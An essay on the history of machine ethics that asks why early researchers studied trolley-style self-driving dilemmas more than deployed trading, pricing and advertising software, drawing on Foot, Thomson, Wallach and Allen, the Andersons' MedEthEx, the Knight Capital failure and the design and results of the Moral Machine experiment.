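# Why early machine ethics studied self-driving dilemmas more than deployed trading, pricing and advertising software

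## Machine ethics, the trolley problem and software that acts on its own

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, took shape in the mid-2000s. Over roughly the next dozen years, its literature turned increasingly to the self-driving dilemma, an imagined situation in which a driverless car cannot avoid a crash and must choose who is harmed. In the 2010s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put such dilemmas to the public through an online platform called the Moral Machine (MIT News). In the same decade, on 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US market regulator, the SEC (2013).

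Knight's software was ordinary. By then programs were also setting prices for online sellers and bidding for advertising space, usually without a person approving each action. Machine ethicists wrote far less about trading, pricing or advertising software than about self-driving cars.

### Machine ethics and computer ethics

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish machine ethics, which deals with what machines themselves do, from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. Anderson and Anderson make the same distinction in *Machine Ethics*. For a program that screens loan applications, a computer ethicist might ask whether a bank should use it at all and who is responsible for its errors. A machine ethicist would ask what principle the program should apply to a borderline applicant and how to write that principle in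 code.

Computer ethics, an older field than machine ethics, had looked at commercial software from early on. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor defined the subject as the study of how computers affect society and of the policies people need for using them ethically. One of his examples was SABRE, a flight-reservation service promoted by American Airlines. It favoured American's flights, sometimes suggesting one when a better flight was available, and a rival, Braniff, sued. Moor used the case to show that programmers can build values into software that its users cannot see. A shortage of work on commercial software in machine ethics therefore need not mean a shortage overall, because some of that work may belong to other fields.

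The founders of machine ethics thought the field included stock-trading programs. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach explains that he and Colin Allen coined the word "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and programs that roam computer networks. He adds that the computer systems most likely to harm a number of people at the time were those controlling power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons.

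Machine ethicists discussed vehicles that had no moral principles built into them, and they could have discussed trading programs in the same way. One could argue for leaving such programs out of the field by using the distinctions in James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent has some automatic safe reaction built in, as a trading program might have a cap on the number of orders it can send. An explicit ethical agent works from general principles of conduct, which it adjusts to fit the case. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. Machine ethicists mostly hoped to build the explicit kind, and a trading program with no moral principles is not yet of that kind. Yet Allen and colleagues discussed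 at some length what the driverless trains of 2006 ought to do, even though they called those trains "ethically oblivious".

### The trolley problem

The self-driving dilemma descends from a puzzle in moral philosophy that had nothing to do with machines. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless the judge finds a culprit for a crime. The judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and are appalled by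 the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

Foot wanted to know what explains the difference, because the answer bore on abortion. Catholic writers relied on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that would be wrong to intend. The doctrine fits the two cases well enough, since the judge needs the one man to die and the driver does not. Foot instead proposed that people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody either way and should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure one person to help five, which the stricter duty forbids.

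*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) presents a case that Foot's explanation does not fit. The trolley driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing at the switch. If the bystander does nothing, five people die, but the bystander has not killed them. Throwing the switch kills one person. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought it clear that the bystander may.

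In another of Thomson's cases, the bystander stands on a footbridge above the track, next to a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Everybody Thomson asked said that this would be wrong, though again one dies and five live. Thomson's explanation is that a bystander may turn an existing threat from more people onto fewer, provided that the means of turning it do not themselves infringe anybody's rights. Moving a trolley onto another track infringes no right of the man standing there (he would not be wronged if it somehow missed him), whereas shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson admitted having no clear account of why turning a threat should be a special case. According to Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem* (also the title of Thomson's paper), Thomson later gave up the view that the bystander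 may throw the switch.

These philosophers worked with pairs of cases. They held the number of deaths fixed, varied how the deaths came about, and asked which principle would account for the change in people's judgement. They were testing principles rather than writing instructions for tram drivers, which is why Foot deliberately set aside the uncertainty of real life. She remarked that the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. The self-driving dilemma keeps the runaway vehicle and usually the certain deaths, but it often drops the second case and asks only what the car should do.

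"The trolley problem" now commonly means the whole family of thought experiments about whether to let several people die or to act so that fewer do. Lillehammer describes a wider sense, in which the phrase means a habit of thinking through schematic cases with few people, few options and outcomes fixed in advance. The legal scholar Barbara Fried had this sense in mind in 2012 when she complained of the trolley problem's "intellectual hegemony" in recent moral philosophy. Her complaint was about moral philosophy in general, so worry over how much attention these cases get did not begin with driverless cars.

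### Trading, pricing and bidding agents

A deployed agent is software in real use that takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. People still write the program and set its limits, and they can switch it off, but they do these things before or after each action.

A trading agent takes in a stream of market data, mainly the prices and quantities that others are offering to buy and sell, along with a record of its own holdings and any customer orders. It uses these to work out whether to trade, how much, at what price and on which exchange, and then places the orders. Some trading agents trade for a firm's own profit, while others carry out customers' instructions. Given a customer's order for 50,000 shares, a program may split it into many small orders, send them out, and subtract each completed trade from what remains. If the subtraction fails, the program keeps sending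 orders. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach mentions financial systems that start millions of transactions on world markets daily.

A pricing agent reads rivals' current prices, the seller's stock and costs, and recent sales. Its rule may be as simple as "one cent below the cheapest rival, but never under $17", so if the cheapest rival charges $20.00, the agent sets a price of $19.99. More elaborate versions use past sales to estimate how many customers each possible price would lose. Either way, the program posts the new price to the shop's page, and may do this many times a day. Pricing also raises moral questions, such as whether the program should charge more for bottled water when a flood increases demand.

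When a person opens a web page, an automated auction offers the empty advertising space to many advertisers at once, along with some facts about the page, the device and often the person. An advertiser's bidding agent estimates how likely the person is to buy and multiplies that by the profit from a sale to get the value of the space. For example, a 0.2% chance of a $40 profit makes the space worth 8 cents. The agent then adjusts for the auction's rules and the remaining budget and sends a bid, all within a fraction of a second, and the winner's advertisement appears. If the advertisement is for a well-paid job, thousands of these calculations determine who sees it.

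### Separate claims about the imbalance

The complaint that machine ethicists studied imaginary crashes and passed over real software contains several claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

The weakest claim, unequal allocation, is that one subject received more attention than another. Counts of papers, citations and news stories are direct evidence on this, but they are only as good as the boundaries used for counting. A search for "trolley problem" picks up papers that mention it only in passing, and a search confined to philosophy journals misses work by economists on pricing software.

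Crowding out is the stronger claim that attention to the dilemmas reduced attention to trading, pricing and advertising software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field published 10 papers on dilemmas and 10 on trading software in one year, and 200 and 20 a decade later. The split has become very unequal, yet work on trading software has doubled. Crowding out would mean that more than 20 papers on trading software would have appeared that year without the dilemmas. There might have been fewer, since a popular puzzle can bring people and money into a field, and some of those people later move to other subjects. Publication totals cannot settle this, but following particular researchers, grants or journals over time would give better evidence of whether one kind of work displaced the other.

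Unequal shares of papers are weak evidence that the choice of subject was a mistake. A subject may deserve more study because more is at stake, because research on it is more likely to make progress (its tractability), or because few people have worked on it (its neglect). A rough model combines these factors. Suppose each doubling of the literature on a subject does the same amount of good, S, which is larger when the stakes and tractability are greater. With n papers already written, the value of one more is then roughly proportional to S/n. Researchers who want to do the most good should write on whichever subject has the higher S/n, until the two are equal. Now suppose there are 90 papers on dilemmas and 10 on trading software. If S is nine times as large for dilemmas, that split is exactly right. If S is the same for both, the next paper on trading software would do nine times as much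 good as the next one on dilemmas.

The dispute is therefore about S and about what to count in n. Evidence on stakes includes records of losses and deaths, findings by regulators, and audit studies, in which outsiders feed controlled inputs to a deployed system and compare the outputs. Evidence on tractability would show whether earlier research changed what engineers built or what regulators required. The count n should include work on the same problem in every field, because a machine ethicist may reasonably leave trading software alone if economists and regulators are already dealing with it adequately. The model also leaves out the value of understanding morality, which was Foot and Thomson's aim. A philosopher who studies car crashes for that reason is not obviously misusing the time.

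Selection bias in topics means choosing what to study for reasons unrelated to how much good the research would do, such as how easily a case fits into a lecture or a headline. This is different from choosing badly, since a biased choice can lead to a valuable subject by luck and even a careful choice can turn out badly. Two kinds of evidence are useful here. One is what researchers said about their choices, though people are not always reliable about their own motives. The other is comparison between subjects that are similar in most respects but differ in something such as how vivid they are.

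The last claim is that the same thing is happening now in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of that work relies on staged tests, which put an AI model in an invented situation to see what it does. Self-driving dilemmas also use invented situations, but they usually record what people think a car should do, whereas staged tests record the behaviour of a real system. The history of machine ethics between 2006 and 2018 cannot establish how alignment researchers divide their effort today. That requires counts of their papers and some check on whether behaviour in staged tests matches behaviour in use.

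## The examples chosen in the founding texts of machine ethics

Allen and colleagues begin *Why Machine Ethics?* with a runaway trolley heading for five workers, and ask what a computer or robot should do at the fork in the track. They wonder whether trolley cases could be "one of the first frontiers for machine ethics", because driverless trains were already running at airports and on some metro lines. They reason that such dilemmas become more likely as a rail network grows more complex. They also ask whether a train should take into account that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other. They do not report any driverless train that had faced such a choice.

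The article later describes a real incident. Allen had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific coast before he tried to use a particular credit card, and the petrol pump rejected it. At the next station a message told him to hand the card to the cashier, but he rang the card company instead. Its central computer had flagged the account as suspicious because of an attempted purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there. An employee listened to his story and removed the flag.

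The card company's computer was a deployed agent, since it acted against a customer before any person had looked at the case. Allen and colleagues use this real example to lead into an imagined one with a life at stake. They remark that refusing somebody a tank of fuel is not usually of "huge moral importance", then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. They do not ask how many honest travellers a bank may strand to stop one thief. They also say that existing software agents violate ethical standards "as a matter of course", and give the example of a search engine that collects legally private data without the user's knowledge, but they do not discuss how a search engine ought to behave.

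Wallach's 2009 article in Philosophy Now also opened with the trolley problem. He followed it with a robot nurse caring for a baby whose crying may reveal a group of people hiding from soldiers. Soon afterwards he named financial networks as a more likely source of harm, but he gave no example involving them.

### Games, killings and refused treatment

Work on moral software began well before the mid-2000s, and some early projects had little to do with trolley problems. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson had programs play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Danielson looked for programs that could do well while cooperating with suitable partners.

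Two pricing agents face a choice like the one in Danielson's games when each can undercut the other or keep its price up. Cooperation is less clearly good here, though, because sellers who keep prices high together harm their customers, who are not players in the game. A researcher could have moved fairly directly from Danielson's games to this pricing problem. Allen and colleagues mention Danielson as a forerunner but do not pursue the games.

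In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a program can count as a moral agent without having a mind. It must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules that govern those changes. A trading agent that learns from its results might qualify, but these criteria leave open what it should do.

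In autumn 2005 the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics. Allen and colleagues list four contributions: a program that learned how to apply informed consent, a way of mechanising the logic of obligation and permission, a neural network for judging ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. Most were attempts to find out whether a computer could do moral reasoning at all.

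The philosopher Marcello Guarini built the neural network. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, described its 22 training cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which Guarini rated permissible. In another, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which he rated impermissible. Most cases also appeared with the names swapped. The trained network could give plausible answers to cases outside its training set. The descriptions already contained everything of moral importance, so the network never had to detect from raw data that somebody's life was at stake.

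Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, chose a medical problem for MedEthEx, a program they developed with Chris Armen. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it can either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. Three duties bear on the choice: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Each action has a score from −2 to +2 for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

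The program compares the two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear. Trying again to persuade the patient might score −1 for autonomy, +2 for avoiding harm and +2 for doing good, while accepting the refusal might score +1, −2 and −2 (these scores are invented). The differences are −2, +4 and +4. If they meet the minimum values set by a rule, the program selects trying again as the better action.

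The Andersons' program derived this rule from examples. Their scheme allowed 18 possible cases, and they gave the program the right answers to four of them, plus the same four with the actions reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program then used inductive logic programming to find a rule that covered all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. The rule agreed with the consensus of medical ethicists on the other 14 cases. As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated this principle before.

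MedEthEx was tested on only fourteen cases, all of a single type. The user also has to make much of the moral judgment before the program begins, by answering questions about how free the patient's decision was and how much harm might follow. Still, MedEthEx shows that to become a research problem in machine ethics, an example needed a short list of actions, a few duties, and experts who agreed on the answers.

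The Andersons then applied the same principle to systems that remind patients to take their medicine, a kind of software already in use. A doctor enters into their program, EthEl, the greatest harm that missing a dose could cause, the number of hours before that harm would occur, and similar figures for the lost benefit. As time passes, the scores for not reminding the patient get worse, and EthEl issues a reminder once that becomes the better action. If the patient ignores it, EthEl uses the same method to determine when to notify the doctor.

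### Cash machines and disaster robots

James Moor's 2006 classification of ethical agents could include commercial software. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) counts software as well as hardware as robots. His implicit ethical agents have built-in safeguards but do not reason about ethics. One example is the cash machine, which checks that a customer has the money and often limits daily withdrawals. He also describes implicit unethical agents, such as a home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam.

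Moor considers implicit ethical agents, machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes, important. But he recommends explicit ethical agents, which work from general principles, as the "paradigm example" for the field, and says that to aim only for implicit ones is "to be content with too little". His example of an explicit agent is a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first, though he admits that explicit ethical robots were still futuristic. A researcher who followed his advice would therefore pass over most software then in use, or treat it as a starting point for something more sophisticated. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, so a researcher could have started with the limits in an existing trading program and added principles to them.

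Cash machines appear again in the introduction to the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*. Anderson and Anderson say a cash machine should not give money to the wrong person, should limit the damage if it does, and should protect the customer's privacy. They set the example aside because designers can anticipate everything the machine might do, which makes safeguards fairly simple to build. They prefer the example of a robot for elderly people, and criticise a demonstration video in which one asks a woman to show her empty pillbox, lectures her on taking her medicine, and tells her "You don't love me anymore" when she has guests and sends it away.

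Predictability is a sensible reason for spending less time on cash machines, whose possible actions an engineer can list. That reason does not apply to trading agents, because nobody can predict how thousands of trading programs from rival firms will respond to one another.

### Automated trading in *Moral Machines*

Wallach had brought up trading software before the first well-known book in the field appeared. In a December 2006 lecture, he argued that the world might be close to the first crisis caused by a machine doing something nobody had expected (Wallach, 2007). He cited the 1997 Asian financial crisis as a precedent, saying that automated trading had made it worse. He did not describe what the programs had done, and moved on to whose morality engineers should put into machines.

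Wallach and Allen (2008) include automated trading in the introduction to *Moral Machines*, as part of an imaginary disaster set on Monday 23 July 2012. Oil is close to $300 a barrel when the price dips slightly, and software at the fictional Orange and Nassau Bank finds a profitable strategy. It emails a quarter of the bank's customers, advising them to buy oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil later at a fixed price. Their buying props up the market while the bank sells futures short to its other customers, betting that the price will fall. The programmers had not planned this scheme, which emerges from "many individually sound principles".

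The emails work too well, and the oil price rises sharply. Software running New Jersey's power grid switches to coal to save money, a coal-fired generator explodes, and half the East Coast loses power. Security software at an airport in Washington flags the blackout as possible terrorism and locks down the airport. In the rush to land planes, two collide near Chicago, killing 157 people on board. A robotic gun on the Mexican border kills three US citizens. In total, hundreds of people die and losses reach billions of dollars.

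The bank's scheme raises a hard problem for anybody who wants to build ethical software, and a machine ethicist could have spent years studying it. Checking a program's rules one at a time will not find a fraud if each rule is acceptable and the fraud comes from their combination. The program, or somebody watching it, would have to detect that the plan as a whole deceives customers.

Wallach and Allen also knew about the real industry, and write that software decisions to buy and sell within seconds make up a significant share of activity on world markets. Soon afterwards, however, they group automated financial systems with robotic pets and vacuum cleaners, as things still far short of fully autonomous machines whose decisions "radically affect human welfare". They add that existing systems already make decisions that affect people's lives, but the grouping is surprising a few pages after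 they describe a bank's software setting off hundreds of deaths.

Wallach and Allen organised the book by method. Some chapters deal with programming a moral theory into a machine, others with letting a machine learn right from wrong, and others with emotions or public policy. Their outline has no chapter on either finance or trains, so it is poor evidence that they preferred transport to trading. They seem to have thought that the main problem was how to make any machine reason morally, and that the answer would apply across many kinds of work.

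### What the authors' blog noticed

In October 2008, Wallach and Allen also used their machine ethics blog to dispute a claim, made in a letter in the *New York Times*, that computers on Wall Street "merely count very fast at the behest of their human masters". They replied that this played down the range of decisions computers were already making on their own. They had earlier discussed a newspaper column by Richard Dooling on the danger of depending on machines, including those in financial markets, and complained that Dooling never asked whether the machines could evaluate the ethics of their own decisions. Another post that month listed finance systems, medical computers and service robots among the limited settings in which developers would work for the next five to ten years.

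After that, trading rarely came up. In the last weeks of 2008 the blog covered military robots more than any other subject. Its posts from May 2010 cover drone strikes, an oil spill, the hacking of cars and an experiment with knife-wielding robots (Wallach and Allen 2010). The surviving text does not mention the "flash crash" of 6 May, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In another post that month, Wallach and Allen joked about Amazon's software ranking a book on controlling lethal military robots among its home security titles.

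Allen (2011) again used banks and shops as examples in *The Future of Moral Machines*, a *New York Times* column. In a passage that Wallach and Allen (2012) reproduced on the blog, Allen observed that much software already operated "without a human in the loop", and that retailers and banks relied on it for everything from card purchases to stock control, which freed people to do other things. In this passage, he used commercial software to illustrate the benefits of automation and did not discuss how it should behave.

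On 2 August 2012, the day after the Knight Capital failure, Wallach and Allen posted a news story about a trading program that had flooded the market with millions of trades. They quoted its opening sentence and linked to it, but added no comment, even on its resemblance to their own imaginary disaster, which they had set on 23 July 2012.

One short post is weak evidence, because blogs are for passing on links and the authors had already admitted by January 2012 that they were falling behind with theirs. But the posts show that they knew about automated trading and heard promptly about at least one of its failures, so lack of information is a poor explanation for their not studying it further.

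### Explicit moral reasoning and the single choice

The aim of putting moral reasoning inside a machine favoured some examples over others. The Andersons illustrated how a computer could follow act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. For each possible action, the computer would calculate

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

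adding up the results for everybody affected, with displeasure counting as negative. It would then choose the action with the highest total. The Andersons themselves preferred a theory with several duties, but MedEthEx needs much the same starting point: a list of the available actions and an account of what each one does to people.

A trolley case specifies two actions, the six people they affect and the certain outcome of each action, so if every death counts equally, the computer only has to compare five with one. A trading agent would need the same information for every order it might send, but the other party to a trade is usually anonymous, and an order's effect on the market depends partly on what other programs do next. Some harms also come from repetition, as when Knight Capital's software sent millions of orders, none of which posed a moral dilemma on its own.

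The card company's computer presents a different difficulty, because an engineer decides in advance how strict it will be with everybody. Suppose, with invented figures, that it checks a million purchases a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A strict setting stops 90 frauds and blocks 2,000 honest customers, while a looser one stops 60 frauds and blocks 300. The strict setting therefore blocks about 57 more honest customers for each additional fraud it stops. When a driver arrives at the pump, the computer only applies the setting the engineer chose. By the founders' own definition, the question then looks like computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their machines.

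Researchers could still have studied commercial software. They could have treated the two settings as the available actions and scored them as the Andersons scored treatment decisions. EthEl already handled a decision that changed from hour to hour. But putting a trading or fraud problem into this form would have taken more work than using a trolley case, which was already in it.

The Andersons also argued for starting with medicine because ethicists agreed more often about medical cases, partly since medicine has a defensible goal in the patient's health. In business, the goal may be to make as much money as possible, with ethics only limiting how. They also warned against letting machines act on their own where ethicists disagree about correct behaviour. This is a fairly direct reason to avoid trading and pricing as a first project, though firms were already using such software without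 that agreement. It doesn't explain why trolley cases were popular, since philosophers had been arguing about them for decades.

Most of the other authors did not explain their examples, and what they wrote is weak evidence of why they chose them. Allen and colleagues may have opened with a trolley because readers would recognise it, since they noted that it was a staple of introductory ethics courses. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen recalled coming to the subject as a philosopher of science and mind with some training in artificial intelligence. He said he began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. This fits the idea that the founders wanted cases on which to test moral theories, but Allen was describing only how his own work began, and he did not explain why he chose a trolley over a credit card.

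## How the self-driving dilemma spread through experiments and the press

In November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay in the *New Yorker* called "Moral Machines", also the title of Wallach and Allen's 2008 book. Marcus expected that within two or three decades automated driving would be so much safer than human driving that it would be immoral, and possibly illegal, for people to drive. Machines would then need ethical systems. In his example, a school bus full of children is speeding towards a driverless car on a narrow bridge. The car can save the children by driving off the bridge, but this may kill its owner.

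Other writers soon took up the bridge case. *How Do We Program Moral Machines?*, a post by a user called nicholast on the technology site Slashdot, asked whether the car should veer off the bridge, and drew 604 comments. The technology writer Nicholas Carr retold the case in a blog post, *Moral code*, replacing the bus with three schoolchildren who end up in the road after a scuffle. John Pavlus objected in *MIT Technology Review* that the real problems with such cars would be practical problems of product and interface design. In a passage that the design firm Experientia reposted in *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*, he predicted that designers, lawyers and consumers would settle these problems, rather than philosophers.

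The philosopher Patrick Lin developed the subject in magazine articles. *Wired* published *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* in July 2013, and the *Atlantic* published Lin's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* later that year. The *Atlantic* article starts with a small branch sticking out over a road. A human driver would drift across the centre line to get round it, but an automated car that obeys the ban on crossing a double line might stop abruptly, and the car behind might hit it. Lin introduced the trolley problem only after this everyday case, asking whether a car should save an adult or a child, and what it should do if there were two, three or ten adults.

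Lin expected readers to object that a car would almost never face such a choice. He answered that programmers must still tell the car how to act in every foreseeable situation, which critics of the dilemma dispute. He added that programmers have time to think, so they bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than a driver who swerves on instinct.

Trading software comes up once in the article, in a passage about insurance. Lin suggested that hackers might cause huge pile-ups of networked cars, and compared this possibility with a real failure, the stock market's flash crash of 2010. He also remarked that robot ethics had so far paid most attention to military drones, which fits what Wallach and Allen's blog was covering in 2008. If driverless cars drew ethicists away from another subject at this point, it was more likely drones than trading software, about which they had written very little.

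In a comment quoted in Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, Lin called the trolley problem "a great entry point and teaching tool" for engineers with no background in ethics, but warned that its fame could keep people from considering other dilemmas. He also asked whether a company might program cars to drive past particular shops as a form of advertising. An article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars* described Lin as one of the few philosophers looking at the ethics of these cars beyond the trolley problem, so even the discussion of driverless cars was apparently focused on that problem.

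### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Lin wrote in an academic chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, that he would mainly raise questions. By 2015 a group of researchers was collecting the public's answers to one of those questions. Two of the researchers, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and the psychologist Azim Shariff, had first met properly in November 2012, in a driverless pod in Abu Dhabi. Lester writes in *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values* that the pods ran along magnetised paths and made almost no decisions.

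The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon ran six online surveys with Shariff and Rahwan between June and November 2015 (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015). They recruited a total of 1,928 US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them 25 cents. *Science* published the paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, in June 2016.

| Survey | Participants | What they judged | Main result |
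|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether a car should kill its one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice, to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it would save one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100 | Median of 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
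| 4 | 267 | How to divide 100 points among different algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should require the sacrifice | Average agreement stayed below the midpoint, even when it would save ten |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law | Median of 59 without the law, 21 with it |

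In the first survey, participants also rated how carmakers ought to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths). The median answer was 85. In the third, participants imagined riding with someone, such as a relative, in a car that would kill them both to save a larger number of pedestrians. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality, but most did not want to own a car that would make it.

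Most participants wanted other people to drive cars that minimise deaths but wanted their own car to protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everybody does better if everybody cooperates but each person is tempted not to. A government could require all driverless cars to minimise deaths, but the sixth survey suggests that many people would then not buy one. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars would prevent 5,200 deaths a year once people adopted them, and that the rule would prevent another 10 a year. If the rule delayed adoption by one week, 100 more people would die, and the rule would take ten years to prevent as many deaths.

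According to this argument, the dilemma could matter even if cars hardly ever faced it, because fear of it could put buyers off. Bonnefon and colleagues predicted that the "emotional saliency" of these cases would bring them wide publicity and disproportionate weight in decisions about the cars. This is a reasonable but awkward reason to study a rare event, because researchers who publicise the dilemma add to the fear that worries them.

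The evidence on buying is weaker than the evidence on approval, because participants were predicting whether they would buy a product that did not exist, shortly after reading how it might kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues said that the gap between approval and willingness to buy reflected early opinion on a new public issue and might not last.

Broadcasters and other researchers picked up the format. In *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, an American radio interview with Lin, host Scott Simon began by asking listeners to imagine ten pedestrians stepping out in front of their driverless car, then brought up a survey from MIT. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) moved the dilemma into a virtual car, citing the *Science* paper and an earlier version of it.

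### How the Moral Machine worked

Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built the Moral Machine website at MIT as a companion to the *Science* paper, and put it online the day the paper came out, 23 June 2016. The site crashed after thirty minutes. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled it on personality quizzes and "engineered" it "to encourage sharing". At the end of a session, users saw which characters they had spared and killed most often and how their priorities compared with other people's, and they could post the results. In October the site twice reached the front page of Reddit, a large discussion forum, and popular video streamers filmed themselves playing it.

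The experiment probably spread so far because its format was built for sharing. The format is a weaker explanation for why the researchers chose the topic, since they had already been studying driverless cars for their *Science* paper.

Every dilemma on the Moral Machine site has a car whose brakes have failed and two groups of one to five characters. One group will die, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. The program draws on 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the results in *Nature* as *The Moral Machine experiment*.

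A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large ones, and higher social status against lower. To build a dilemma about age, the program picked one to five pairs, each with a younger and an older character of the same sex, such as a boy and a man. It put all the younger characters in one group and the older ones in the other. There are six possible pairs, and 461 ways to pick one to five of them if repeats are allowed.

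The program then set three more attributes at random, which makes nine in all. The first was which group would die if the car stayed on course (two possibilities). The second was whether both groups were pedestrians or one of them was in the car, and if so which (three possibilities). The third was whether there were no crossing signals, a particular group was crossing legally, or that group was crossing illegally (three possibilities). Each combination of characters could therefore appear in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions. Awad and colleagues counted 1,421,927 combinations of the six character attributes, which gives 25,594,686 possible dilemmas. The thirteenth dilemma in each session was completely random.

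One of the dilemmas that Awad and colleagues illustrate is about age. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Each group has three people, two of them male, so neither number nor gender gives a reason to prefer one group. Suppose a user clicks on the picture in which the car stays on course. For the analysis, that click becomes two rows of data:

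| Group | Age | Position | Signal | Dies if the car | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two elderly men, elderly woman | Older | Pedestrians | Crossing illegally | Stays on course | 0 |
| Man, woman, boy | Younger | Passengers | None | Swerves | 1 |

The user may have wanted to save the younger group, protect the passengers, penalise people who cross illegally, or stop the car from swerving. All four motives lead to the same click, so nobody can tell from the click alone which of them the user had.

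The researchers separated the motives by averaging over many dilemmas, a method called conjoint analysis. Other users saw similar groups with the signals changed, or with the elderly people in the car, or with the younger group in the path of a car that stayed on course. Chance decided these details, so once the researchers had corrected for some versions being more common than others, the details balanced out. What remained was the effect of age:

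ΔP = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

For age, ΔP was 0.49. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the younger group must have survived about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The click in the example would count towards the estimates for age and swerving. It would not count towards the estimate for obeying the law, because Awad and colleagues based that estimate only on dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. It also would not count towards the estimate for passengers, which they based only on dilemmas without signals.

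### What the clicks added up to

The *Nature* paper covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, or roughly 17 decisions each. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People had a much weaker preference for keeping the car on course over swerving. They kept it on course about 53% of the time, a difference of 0.06 between the two options.

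The sizes of these effects depend partly on the design. The main analysis measured the effect of age using only dilemmas that set younger people against older ones, and the effect of gender using only those that set women against men. Awad and colleagues point out that if they had given equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups, the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would have halved, with age falling to about 0.25. The effects of swerving, position and legality would have grown. The ranking of the nine preferences is therefore less reliable than the direction of each one.

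Awad and colleagues scored the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on each of the nine attributes, then grouped countries with similar scores and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters had a similar, moderate preference for sparing people who obeyed the law.

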